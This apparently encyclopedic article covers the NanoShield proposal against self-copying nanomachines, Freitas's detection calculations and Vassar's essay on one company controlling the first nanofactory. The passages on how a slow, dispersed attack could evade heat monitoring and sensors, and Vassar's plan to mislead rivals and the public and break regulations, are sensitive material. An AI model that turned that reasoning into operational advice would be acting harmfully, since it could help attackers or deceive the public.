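# Michael Vassar and the NanoShield proposal on nanotechnology risk

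## Vassar's early work and the fear of self-copying nanomachines

NanoShield is a proposal for a worldwide defence against destructive machines too small to see. Michael Vassar and the nanotechnology theorist Robert A. Freitas Jr. wrote it in 2006 for the Lifeboat Foundation, an American nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. That year Vassar also wrote an essay for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a think tank, on how a company might profit from nanotechnology and keep control of it. In early 2009 he became president of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

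That technology is molecular nanotechnology (MNT), proposed machinery that would build products by placing atoms or molecules in exact positions. Nobody has built it. The oldest fear about it is that some of the machines could copy themselves, using living things as raw material.

### Vassar before the Singularity Institute

According to the Lifeboat Foundation's online profile, *Michael Vassar*, he went to Penn State at 16 to study biochemistry. There he learned about molecular nanotechnology (MNT) and organised transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities. He worked in several biology laboratories, then at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology on soft lithography, which prints very small patterns with flexible stamps. He later turned to economics and business. His own announcement as president, MIRI's *Introducing Myself*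 (2009), also lists an MBA from Drexel University, time with the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan, a job at Aon and the founding of SirGroovy.com, an online music licensing firm.

In the announcement, dated 16 February 2009, Vassar wrote that he had been taking over the institute's management for a few weeks. He held the post until January 2012, according to Edge's *Michael Vassar*.

Vassar had been involved in this community for years by then. In October 2006, Wikipedia's article on the Lifeboat Foundation listed him as the foundation's Director of Long-term Strategy. He wrote his CRN essay as a member of CRN's Global Task Force. In 2007 he helped the Singularity Institute with a challenge grant, in which a donor matches what others give. His Lifeboat Foundation profile credits him with raising the $200,000, but Vassar claimed only a major role in arranging the matching funds.

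Eric Klien started the foundation in 2002. Its stated purpose is to help humanity survive existential risks, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined such a risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The foundation sorts its programmes into "shields" against particular dangers and "preservers" for surviving them, and it also promotes space colonies as a backup for the species. By October 2006 it had 221 scientific advisers, three of them Nobel laureates.

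A board that size is weak evidence that experts endorsed any one programme. Klien recruited by email, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his refusal in *Missing the boat*. He told Klien that he generally distrusts predictions about specific future technologies, especially the kind a science fiction writer would imagine. In January 2026 the Lifeboat Foundation home page still listed NanoShield, as version 0.90.2.13.

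### Drexler's warning

Two hypothetical machines come up throughout this literature. A nanofactory is a desktop machine that would make large products, including more nanofactories, by molecular manufacturing (another name for MNT). An ecophage is a free-living nanomachine that would copy itself by consuming living matter. Both depend on mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by pressing a positioned tool tip against a workpiece. This controls which atoms meet, whereas in ordinary chemistry the molecules of mixed reagents collide at random.

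Eric Drexler, the engineer whose writings established the field, warned in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field named this the gray goo problem, and Drexler thought a simple laboratory accident might start it. He proposed an active shield, a standing defence of nanomachines that would find and destroy hostile ones. Bostrom compared it to an immune system for the planet.

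Bostrom also thought a destructive replicator looked considerably easier to design than a defence against it, so the weapon would probably exist for a period before the shield did. In his rough ranking of sudden extinction scenarios, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. Accidental gray goo came sixth, because engineers could avoid self-copying or make the machines depend on a chemical not found in nature. Drexler came to much the same view. The New Atlantis' *Notes & Briefs* reported that he had backed away from the gray goo scenario, and he later told the charity evaluator GiveWell that it could not happen by accident.

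### How fast ecophages could spread

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to quantify Drexler's "matter of days". In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas later described NanoShield as partly a response to Drexler's suggestion and to this analysis.

He began with growth alone. If each machine needs a time τ to build its own mass, the population's mass after time t is

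M = M₀ e^(t/τ).

Freitas put the smallest workable ecophage at about 70 million atoms, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and the shortest plausible replication time, τ, at about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. Earth's total biomass is about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, of which about 23% is carbon, enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon-rich machines. At the 100-second rate, one ecophage and its descendants would reach that mass in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

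But the machines also have to reach their food. Drifting on the wind at about 10 metres per second, ecophages from a single release site would need roughly a month to cover the globe. An attacker could cut this to 40 minutes with a million evenly spaced sites, so distance protects much better against an accident than against a planned attack. When the Lifeboat Foundation gave Freitas its Guardian Award, it credited him with showing that one uncoordinated attack at one location could end all life within three hours (*2006 Guardian Award Winners Develop Defenses Against Harmful Nanotechnology and Biotechnology*, 2006). His paper gives about a month for that case, before any allowance for heat.

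Scarce elements could slow copying further. Some published nanomachine designs need a much higher proportion of sulphur than living things and rocks contain, so copying might take up to 41 times longer, although a better design could need less.

### Why waste heat gives them away

Taking molecules apart and rebuilding them as diamond-like structures releases heat. Freitas took from Drexler a figure of about 100 megajoules per kilogram, for processes that nobody has optimised for efficiency. If ecophages work too fast, they warm the planet until someone notices, and eventually until their food burns or boils. The shortest time in which they can release a quantity of heat E while keeping the Earth's surface at or below a temperature T is

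t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P),

where R is the Earth's radius, ε is how well the surface radiates (0.97 here), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and P is the sunlight absorbed, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The first term under the line is what the planet radiates at temperature T. Subtracting the sunlight leaves the room for extra heat.

The formula gives a surface temperature of 281 kelvin without ecophages. Freitas assumed they could warm the surface by about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection by climatologists. At 285 kelvin, the planet radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun. The total heat to be radiated is 5 × 10¹⁵ kg times 10⁸ joules per kilogram, or 5 × 10²³ joules. Dividing that by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounded to 20.

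Spread over 5 × 10⁷ seconds and the Earth's 5.10 × 10¹⁴ square metres, 5 × 10²³ joules comes to just under 20 watts per square metre. That is some 400 times the heat flowing up from the Earth's interior, which is about 0.05 watts per square metre on Freitas's figures. The ecophages' total output would be around a thousand times the human power generation he assumed, so it would be hard to hide.

The time depends heavily on how hot the attacker is willing to let the planet get, and on how efficient the machines are. Freitas tabulated both, and in more familiar units some of his results are:

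| Surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4°C of warming) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The 20-month estimate is less certain than it looks. It multiplies Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished machine by the whole biomass, but the carbon supply would let only about 23% of that mass become machines. Freitas also estimated that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat in the original calculation. With that figure, the same four degrees allows about four months, which is still a long warning compared with Drexler's days. Efficiency is a bigger worry, because Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram was possible in theory, and that would cut the warning to hours. Freitas replied that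 no known design comes close and that photosynthesis, after eons of evolution, still uses about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon it fixes. This seems a good reason to doubt that early machines would be so efficient, but a much weaker reason to doubt that later ones would be.

Another objection is that the oceans could in principle absorb the heat of a burning biosphere and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. Freitas answered that ecophages would sit on the vegetation, under a layer of still air that conducts heat poorly, so most of the heat would stay where they were working. He called these estimates crude and left the effects of weather for others to analyze.

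The population also reaches the heat limit early. With τ at 100 seconds and a ceiling of 300 kelvin, it does so after converting only 0.001% of the biomass, with about 17 doublings to go. The limit then holds conversion to a steady rate, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before, and the last takes about four months. About an eighth of the biomass would be gone after one month and half after four. A defender who is watching would have a few weeks to act while nearly all of the biosphere was still there.

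An attacker could avoid the heat signal by having the replicators consume biomass slowly. Freitas estimated that natural regrowth might keep pace if they removed less than a threshold somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the biomass a year, and direct sampling of soil and water could find the machines in the meantime. Airborne replicators, built from elements in the air and powered by sunlight, are harder to counter. In his model, they could go from blocking 1% of the sunlight, the level at which he expected instruments to detect them, to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. He proposed removing them from the air with fine nets carried by defensive nanorobots that do not copy themselves. He also described an attacker who first breeds replicators quietly and then switches them all from copying to destruction, when the defender's only remaining advantage is having prepared in advance.

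So the paper is reassuring only if somebody keeps watch and has defences ready. Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-foraging artificial replicators, continuous infrared monitoring from satellites, and a long research programme on countermeasures. The NanoShield proposal was an attempt to design the defence.

### Whether anyone can build such machines

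All of this assumes that MNT is possible, which scientists have disputed for decades. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who debated Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*. GiveWell's June 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, found no consensus and no generally accepted proof or refutation. A US National Academy of Sciences report identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed or error rates of such systems. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and had seen no evidence for the machines in the peer-reviewed literature, though GiveWell noted that only two pages of the Society's report discussed the question.

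Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, thought the technology might never be feasible but pointed to ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins from coded instructions. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build to a plan, but they work in water with soft parts, so they provide little evidence about whether the stiff diamond machinery Freitas had in mind is feasible.

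Much better experimental evidence has since come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose authors include Freitas and his long-time collaborator Ralph Merkle. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface. In the inverted mode, tall molecules stand on the surface and a flat silicon chip comes down to meet them, so each molecule serves as both the probe and the tool.

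Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used such tools to place carbon atoms in pairs. They first stripped hydrogen from two chosen spots on the chip and removed the iodine atom that caps the tool's carbon pair. Then they turned off the voltage and brought the chip and tool together until a bond formed. As the two separated, the pair broke away from the tool and stayed on the chip. According to Future Timeline (2026), this matters for the old argument because sceptics had objected to picking up an atom and letting it go, and here the carbon starts out as part of the tool. Placing a single pair worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). More complicated steps succeeded 84% to 97% of the time, and the largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms.

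Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used a redesigned tool to remove silicon atoms from a surface. The tool removed an atom in all 163 attempts, and the team used it to remove about ten in sequence.

These results contradict the claim that mechanosynthesis cannot work at all, but they are still very far from an ecophage. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic commentary, accepts that the experiments fall short of a molecular assembler. Freitas's smallest ecophage has 70 million atoms. The best success rate for adding carbon is 97% per step, and at that rate 100 steps in a row would all succeed about one time in twenty. A nanofactory could check its work and discard the failures, but an ecophage would have little room inside to do this.

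Temperature is a further obstacle. The carbon work was done at 4 kelvin and the silicon removal at 4 and 77 kelvin, while an ecophage would have to copy itself outdoors at around 300 kelvin. Freitas has suggested that building diamond this way may be too error-prone at ordinary temperatures for ecophages to reproduce, a hypothesis he named thermal censorship. A nanofactory could avoid this problem with a small refrigerator. The Ottawa experiments cannot yet test the hypothesis because they were done on silicon at low temperatures.

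## What NanoShield proposed and whether it could work

Vassar and Freitas designed NanoShield for a world in which ecophages work. Freitas cites the 2006 text under both their names, with Vassar's first, and the Lifeboat Foundation credits them both. The foundation's international spokesman later made "major additions" to the concept, according to The Space Show's *Philippe Van Nedervelde*, so some features may not be Vassar's. The version number is still below 1.0, which usually marks an unfinished draft.

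The description below is based on the Lifeboat Foundation's short summaries and a critique by the proposal's Russian translator, not on the proposal's full text. The foundation published the critique, a list of 18 objections, on its blog on 14 February 2009 without a byline. The translator was almost certainly Alexei Turchin, a Russian transhumanist who writes about global catastrophes. The foundation credits him with all the Russian translations on its site in its profile of him, *Alexei Valerievich Turchin*.

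### Detection and response

The proposal opens by conceding that biological weapons and new diseases are probably the most immediate danger to life on Earth. The foundation's plan for those was BioShield, a $100 billion programme against viruses. NanoShield was meant for a later danger. According to the translator, it dealt separately with ecophages and with nonreplicating nanoweapons, which are made by molecular manufacturing but do not copy themselves. He also reports its prediction that an ecophage attack would have two phases, with the machines first multiplying and then turning to destruction.

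The Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ* describes the defence as an "active, distributed sensing and response system", or immune system, that would detect and stop bad uses of nanotechnology. The foundation considered it more sophisticated than Drexler's active shield because it had nonspecific as well as specific immunity. The FAQ does not define these terms. In biology, specific immunity recognises one particular invader, as an antibody does, while nonspecific immunity, such as skin or fever, works against invaders of any kind.

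On that reading, a specific response would be a defensive machine built to find and dismantle one known design of ecophage. Defenders could not build it until they had caught an ecophage and worked out how to attack it. At Freitas's fastest copying rate, a population doubles about every 69 seconds, so it could double 52 times during an hour of analysis if nothing slowed it down. A nonspecific response needs no analysis and could start at once, but it damages whatever else is in the area.

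Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) mentions two of the planned weapons. In it, Van Nedervelde said the foundation would not pay for "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms" in the near future. Utility fog is a proposed swarm of tiny robots that link arms to form solid shapes. A curtain of these robots could presumably seal off an infested area while lasers burned the machines inside. Both weapons would be nonspecific, since neither depends on the ecophage's design. The translator's critique suggests that nuclear strikes were another option.

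The Lifeboat Foundation did not expect its defences to be perfect, and it describes its bunker programme as a fallback in case NanoShield fails "globally or locally". Van Nedervelde also proposed SecurityPreserver, a surveillance programme for catching attackers before they can build anything. The foundation illustrates it with "smart dust", invisible millimetre-sized computers spread everywhere for surveillance. These precautions are consistent with what the researcher Anders Sandberg told Bostrom in August 1997, in an email thread headed *Goo prophylaxis*. Bostrom had asked whether anyone had studied the feasibility of active shields. Sandberg replied that natural immune systems do fairly well, though they use a noticeable amount of energy, and concluded that shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect.

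### A slow and hidden attack

Curtains, lasers and bombs suit an outbreak in one place, but the translator described an attack that would never be concentrated in one place. The ecophages would first multiply slowly, keeping as far apart as they could, until about one occupied every cubic metre of soil, water and air. Only then would they start copying quickly, everywhere at once, so burning them out would mean burning the whole surface of the planet. They would also build "soldiers" that do not copy themselves, to disable the shield first, much as HIV attacks the immune system.

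The quiet phase needs surprisingly little material. Take an ecophage of 10⁻¹⁵ kg, which is several hundred times heavier than Freitas's smallest. After 50 doublings its descendants weigh

10⁻¹⁵ kg × 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 kg.

The oceans hold about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres of water, so reaching one ecophage per cubic metre would take another ten doublings, for a total mass of about 1.3 tonnes. At one doubling a week, the attacker would be ready in 14 months. Building 1.3 tonnes of machines at 100 megajoules per kilogram releases about as much heat as burning 20 barrels of oil, far too little for an infrared satellite to detect when spread across the world's oceans over a year.

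The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil worried about the same kind of attack. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, he calculated that seeds already spread through the biosphere could each multiply a thousand trillionfold in about 50 doublings, or 90 minutes. He concluded that a nanotechnology immune system must be able to catch dangerous replication even at very low concentrations.

The 90-minute figure cannot be right for the whole biosphere if Freitas's heat calculation is even roughly correct. Burning the biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, and doing so in 90 minutes would produce heat about a hundred times as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight. The heat would destroy the ecophages long before they finished. Seeding them in advance would save the month they would otherwise spend drifting on the wind, but the heat limit would still apply.

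That is much less reassuring for people than for forests. Ecophages that take 100 seconds to build their own mass, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, give off a million watts per kilogram. Freitas's four-degree detection threshold corresponds to about 10¹⁶ watts, so an attacker could have 10¹⁰ kg of machines, or ten million tonnes, before the warming reached it. The translator repeats, without a source, a claim that a few kilograms of nanoweapons could kill everyone on Earth. Even if the true figure were a million times larger, the global temperature would not reveal the attack in time.

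So the defence against a hidden attack has to be direct sampling, which Freitas had already recommended for slow ecophages in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. The translator, however, expected sampling to produce a great many false alarms. Citing a zoology textbook, he put the number of living things in a cubic metre of North Atlantic water at 77 million, and many of them move, reproduce and give off heat, as ecophages would.

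The sensors would need a very low false-alarm rate. At a density of one ecophage per cubic metre, a sample of three cubic metres has a 95% chance of containing at least one, along with about 230 million organisms. A sensor that mistook one organism in a million for an ecophage would raise 230 false alarms. If the ecophages doubled every week, finding them ten weeks earlier would require about a thousand times as much water, slightly more than an Olympic swimming pool holds, and the same sensor would raise over 200,000 false alarms.

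The problem of false alarms seems manageable if the ecophages are made of diamond, since plankton is not, and a second chemical test could rule out nearly all of them. But the translator also suggested that ecophages might be fully biological at some stage, with their blueprints stored in DNA. The foundation's FAQ calls such organisms "green goo" and states that the same precautions and defences apply to them, without explaining how a sensor would distinguish them from ordinary microbes. The objection looks close to decisive for living ecophages, at least when it comes to detecting them before an attack begins.

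### Keeping ahead of the attacker

Even if the sensors worked, the shield would have to exist before the first attack, and the translator argued that it would have to stay technically ahead of the ecophages from then on. He compared it to missile defence, which is far harder to build, technically and politically, than the missiles it is meant to stop. A primitive ecophage could destroy the biosphere, while a worldwide shield would need years of further engineering and a political settlement. Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion about replicators in 2002.

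According to the translator, the proposal's answer was that defenders would outnumber people building ecophages by many orders of magnitude. He thought computer viruses showed the opposite, since virus writers far outnumber antivirus firms and most antivirus programs interfere with one another. Terrorists could also pose as defenders and release a protective system with a hidden switch.

Headcount may be the wrong comparison, because one attacker needs to succeed only once. The foundation itself thought an attack would be cheap, and its FAQ estimates that it would take about the same resources as the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. But defenders could have a head start. If the first people to build a nanofactory are responsible and use it to build a shield before anyone else has one, they don't need to win a long race between equals. The shield therefore depends on who builds the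 first nanofactory and how long they stay ahead.

The foundation's general policy was to speed up defensive technologies, because it thought slowing down dangerous ones was usually not feasible. This is fairly easy to justify for viruses, since a vaccine is not much of a weapon, but harder to justify for nanotechnology. The translator noted that anything that can fight ecophages can also be used in a war between states that have nanoweapons. A country that saw its rival building a shield would therefore have reason to fear it. The shield also requires mature molecular manufacturing, and work on that technology brings ecophages closer too.

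He also thought the proposal assumed that the shield would come before self-improving, superhuman AI. He expected the two technologies to mature at about the same time, in which case the AI could design a better shield, or a way through any shield humans had built.

Some of the 18 objections are weaker. One recommends converting all the matter on Earth into protective nanorobots in advance, and another depends on the discovery of cold fusion.

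### Who would control the shield

A system able to destroy machines anywhere on Earth would be dangerous in itself. The foundation's FAQ listed oppression by the shield's owners, software bugs and takeover by hackers as possible side effects. John Robert Marlow, who wrote the novel *Nano*, had earlier called Drexler's active shields "seemingly suicidal" in Nanotechnology Now (2004). He admitted that having no viable alternative troubled him, and he eventually proposed one, the "Superswarm Option", for discussion and improvement rather than for use.

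The translator found a tension in the proposal's reasoning. It seemed to assume that anyone has a tiny chance of becoming a terrorist who wants to destroy the world, which becomes a serious danger across billions of people. But people would also run the shield, and one wrong command from them could destroy everything. A few hundred operators are much less likely to include such a person than billions of nanofactory owners are, though a rogue operator would not have to build anything or hide it from anyone.

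The translator reports that the proposal relied on many overlapping controls to keep hackers out. The FAQ does not promise complete safety, although he thought the proposal did. Overlapping controls help a great deal when they fail independently. If an intruder has a one in a hundred chance of getting past each of three such controls, the chance of getting past all three is one in a million. When the controls share software, or one person can switch them all off, the chance may be nearer one in a hundred. The translator added that every extra control makes the system more complicated and harder to predict, and he feared that the shield could attack what it should protect, as in an autoimmune disease.

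A later proposal was meant to limit abuse by the owners. *Cyber Nano and AGI Risks Decentralized Approaches to Reducing Risks* (2018) argues that deliberate abuse is a greater worry than accidents, even with the most advanced nanotechnology, and that current weapons monitoring could not detect nanoweapons being developed. It suggests that automated monitoring could enforce an arms control agreement if the software were secure enough, and that the public would trust the system only if its design were open and decentralised.

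NanoShield apparently also called for transparency of information, and the translator asked whether this meant that everyone could read the description of an ecophage. He preferred watching a small number of nanotechnologists to spreading their knowledge among billions of people. But it should be possible to publish how the monitors work while keeping weapon designs private. The foundation did not favour publishing everything either, and it objected when the US government posted the genome of the 1918 influenza virus online.

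The translator also argued that NanoShield would be useless unless it covered the whole Earth, because ecophages could multiply in any area outside it until nobody could resist them. He concluded that NanoShield could come only after the world had been politically unified, probably by a world war or by a disaster that NanoShield was supposed to prevent.

Coverage would have to be dense as well as wide. In 1997, Bostrom had pointed out to Sandberg that if a shield were only a wall, blowing a hole in it might take far fewer resources than rebuilding it. Sandberg answered that animals solve the same problem with an immune system throughout the body, behind the skin.

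The translator's conclusion is too strong, though. Satellites can look for heat in a country that refuses to cooperate, and ecophages drifting out of it would still need weeks to spread. A gap in the shield therefore gives the attacker time and privacy, but the rest of the shield remains useful. A treaty might also be enough without a world government. In its FAQ, the foundation calls for a strict, enforceable agreement among all governments on weapons development, with full transparency, and warns that a single world government would have a "frightening potential for oppression". It concedes that such an agreement would not be easy to achieve. A shield that fills the air and soil of every country would surely be even harder to agree on, since each government would have to let in machines it did not fully control.

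Aaronson raised a more general doubt in his letter declining to join the foundation's board. He distrusted technological forecasts, including those about self-replicating machines. He did not address Freitas's calculations, and a danger's unfamiliarity is a poor reason to dismiss it. But his doubt does apply to NanoShield, whose designers had to guess how ecophages would feed, spread and hide decades before anyone could build one. It made sense to ask first whether such machines could copy themselves outdoors at all, and this was the only part of the programme that the foundation tried to fund.

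### The thermal censorship study

In November 2007 the Lifeboat Foundation appealed on its blog and Facebook for donations to NanoShield, which it called a long-term research project. On 7 January 2008 it launched the NanoShield Fund. The fund's immediate goal was to pay Freitas to study thermal censorship, his idea that ecophages could not copy themselves reliably outdoors. He asked for $30,000, with $10,000 in the first autumn and the rest over the following year.

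Freitas and Merkle had been calculating how the individual steps of building diamond would go. The reactions appeared extremely reliable at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but at about 300 kelvin several critical steps seemed to have competing reactions that could put an atom in the wrong place or give it the wrong bonds.

A finished machine can survive a broken part if it carries spares, but a machine under construction is more fragile because each atom has to attach to the ones already in place. An ecophage also has no room for spare production lines, so one uncorrectable mistake ruins the copy and leaves the parent stuck partway through.

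Standard chemistry gives a rough idea of how reliable the reactions would have to be. If a wrong reaction has to get over an energy barrier that is higher than the right one's by ΔE, it happens in a fraction of cases of about

e^(−ΔE/kT),

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose Freitas's smallest ecophage copies itself by placing 70 million atoms one at a time, and that a single error finishes off both the copy and the parent. The population then grows only if more than half of all copies succeed, which requires fewer than about one error in 100 million placements. At 80 kelvin an extra barrier of 0.13 electronvolts is enough to achieve this. At 300 kelvin it takes 0.48 electronvolts. For comparison, breaking an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6.

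Thermal censorship therefore depends on whether any essential step has a competing reaction with an extra barrier below about half an electronvolt. A careful calculation could find such reactions, so the study was worth far more than its price. Ruling out ecophages would be much harder, because a different tool or sequence of steps might avoid the bad reaction, and a designer who wanted a working ecophage would look for such an alternative.

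It is unclear whether the foundation ever raised the $30,000 or whether Freitas finished the study. Related work continued, and in 2011 Freitas and three colleagues published *Analysis of Diamondoid Mechanosynthesis Tooltip Pathologies Generated via a Distributed Computing Approach*, on defects in the tool tips, another possible source of error. Freitas has headed Nanofactory Corporation since June 2008 and Nanofactory CBN since September 2017. People building refrigerated nanofactories have little need to know how the reactions behave at room temperature.

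Freitas expected a positive result to make ecophages much easier to defend against and the world measurably safer. It would do little about nonreplicating nanoweapons, the other half of the threat that NanoShield addressed. A refrigerated nanofactory could still make them in any quantity, and Freitas noted that machines that do no mechanosynthesis would run well at room temperature. If thermal censorship holds, most of the remaining danger from diamond machinery would therefore come from whoever owns the nanofactories. Biological ecophages would also escape the limit, since bacteria already copy themselves in warm water.

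## Vassar's case for keeping the first nanofactory under one company's control

If the main danger comes from whoever owns the nanofactories, it matters who builds the first one and what they do with it. In *Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), his essay for CRN, Vassar wrote that a private company would probably build it, and he wanted that company to keep the technique to itself or share it with a few partners at most. CRN's founders feared many of the same dangers but did not want any company to have a monopoly.

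### CRN and its Task Force

Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002 and ran it as volunteers. Within a few months they had identified 11 separate risks of molecular nanotechnology (MNT), which they announced in *CRN publishes list of future nanotech dangers* (2003). Accidental gray goo did not worry them much. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes their list of what a gray goo machine would have to fit into one tiny package: a means of moving around, a protective shell, complete blueprints with computers to read them, a way to digest whatever it finds, and the machinery to build copies. The building devices inside a nanofactory could not work outdoors and would stop if unplugged. CRN's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003) concluded that nonreplicating nanoweapons might be worse and more imminent than gray goo.

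CRN put military power first when Cascio (2006) asked for its top concerns in *Revolution in a Box*. Even a medium-sized nation would become a superpower if it alone had the technology, which gives its rivals a reason to race or to strike first. Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing* explains that such a race might be less stable than the nuclear one because the weapons would be easier to build in secret, easier to use, and out of date too quickly to be worth stockpiling. CRN's other concerns included crime, unemployment, environmental damage from cheap goods, and deaths if legal restrictions kept the benefits from people who needed them.

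Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, wanted to build the controls into the nanofactory and then let everyone have one. It would be about the size of a microwave oven and would need a central controller's permission to make anything. It would accept only designs with the controller's cryptographic signature, and it could disable itself permanently if anyone disconnected it. Inventors could still assemble new products from ready-made blocks of about a billion atoms each. As long as no block contained machinery for mechanosynthesis, nobody could use them to make an unrestricted nanofactory. They argued that a second, independent project would be far easier and far more dangerous than the first, so it was best to leave nobody with a strong reason to start one.

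A single successful break-in could defeat this scheme. Phoenix and Treder cite Drexler's estimate that a tabletop factory could copy itself in an hour. At that rate, one unlocked nanofactory could become more than 16 million within a day, if its owner could find the materials.

In August 2005, CRN announced a Global Task Force of more than 60 experts to work out policies for the technology. The task force's first project was a collection of about 20 essays on its members' greatest concerns. The journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* published essays from the collection in March and May 2006, and Vassar's essay appeared on 8 May. It conflicts directly with one of the conditions for responsible development that CRN had given Cascio, which was to prevent a monopoly by any one nation, bloc of nations or multinational corporation.

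### Who would build the first nanofactory

Vassar assumed that somebody would develop MNT within 20 years, in a world much like that of 2006, and that rivals would need a few years to catch up. He also assumed that the developers would be highly rational and well informed, and would seek fairly short-term profit while avoiding the worst risks.

The 20 years ended in May 2026 without a nanofactory. Treder (2005), in *A Time to Prepare*, was even more confident and expected molecular manufacturing probably by 2015 and almost certainly by 2020. These missed dates show that people close to the field misjudged how hard the work was, and Vassar's lead of "a few years" is a guess of the same kind. They do not refute his argument about what a company should do if it succeeds.

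Vassar expected a company to build the first nanofactory because of technology's recent history. Governments had developed many important technologies during and after the Second World War, but he thought virtually every significant one in the last few decades had commercial or recreational origins. In his view, public programmes on cancer, AIDS, space travel and fusion had failed almost completely.

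This is too critical of governments, since one of Vassar's own proposals relies on GPS, which the US military built during the period he was describing. Still, the strongest recent experiments on mechanosynthesis come from a private company in Ottawa, as he would have expected. That company publishes its methods and success rates, though he would presumably have advised against doing so.

Vassar then argued that the technique must not spread. He expected that if the company simply patented the nanofactory, other countries and criminal organisations would copy it, probably leading to unstable arms races, deliberately made gray goo and oppressive governments. CRN was less sure that the number of owners mattered as much. It told Cascio that there would be a substantial danger of disastrous abuse even if only a thousand people or groups had the technology, and that a million might not be much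 worse.

Which of them is right depends on how dangerous a typical owner is. If owners act independently and each has a chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of n owners does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand, a thousand owners create a 63% chance of disaster each year, and a million make it practically certain. If p is one in a million, the yearly chance is 0.1% with a thousand owners and 63% with a million. CRN's remark therefore holds only if the typical owner is quite dangerous. Five owners would create a yearly chance of about 0.5% even at the higher value of p, which is a strong point in favour of Vassar's plan. However, the formula counts the company as one owner, and Vassar expected it to employ thousands of researchers.

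### How the company would stay ahead

Vassar thought the company could slow the spread of MNT while making a great deal of money. High prices would tempt rivals to develop MNT themselves, while low prices would leave little profit, and either could bring antitrust action. He proposed keeping prices fairly low and making the costs look enormous.

After secretly building a nanofactory, the company would keep publicly spending borrowed money on research supposedly aimed at inventing one. Meanwhile, it would sell diamonds, slightly better computers and cheap carbon nanotubes as if they were early results of that research. When it announced the nanofactory, rivals would think it had taken a long and very expensive project to build, and many of the experts they needed would already work for the company. The apparent expense would also make the company's profits easier to defend in public.

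The products would have built-in limits. For example, a locator could switch off a cheap version outside the poor region where it was licensed, so that the company could charge more elsewhere. Vassar believed that such physical products could be harder to hack than software. He wanted broad patents on things such as self-replicating machines that would not reveal how a nanofactory works. Even a patent that a court later overturned would be valuable if it delayed a competitor by a few months.

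To prevent theft, Vassar suggested making nanofactories too large to steal unnoticed, giving each a way to destroy itself, and ensuring that no employee knew how to build a whole one. To deter governments from seizing the technology, he proposed that the company open plants in countries with little respect for private property and wait for one of them to take the equipment. The company would then destroy the seized equipment and refuse to trade with that country, as a warning to the others.

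Fuel would be one of the first large products. Floating platforms would use sunlight to split water, combine the hydrogen with carbon from the air to make hydrocarbons, and build more platforms. Since oil sells on a world market, a country that refused the company's fuel would hardly affect its sales. If regulations slowed the work too much, Vassar thought it might be acceptable to break them and hire lawyers to delay the fines until they no longer mattered.

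Vassar wanted the company to borrow as much as possible throughout. Selling shares would mean giving up control, whereas a company growing this fast would soon outgrow its old debts, and its creditors would want it to survive. He expected the public to turn hostile eventually, and heavy borrowing at that point could raise interest rates and make government more expensive to run, which would slow any official response.

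Instead of keeping the technique secret, or at a later stage of the plan, the company could share it with a few partners who understood the dangers. They would compete in safe products, so the company would not look like a monopoly and the market would look full to anyone else. Vassar expected the company to keep the largest share, based on a standard economic model in which firms enter a market one after another and each commits to a quantity. In this model, if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, each firm sells half as much as the one before it.

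In the same model, if all the firms have the same constant production costs, each additional firm halves the first company's profit. Three partners would leave it with an eighth of what it would earn alone, unless they paid to join. That gives the company a commercial reason to keep the group small, which suits Vassar's purpose, and also a reason to have no partners at all.

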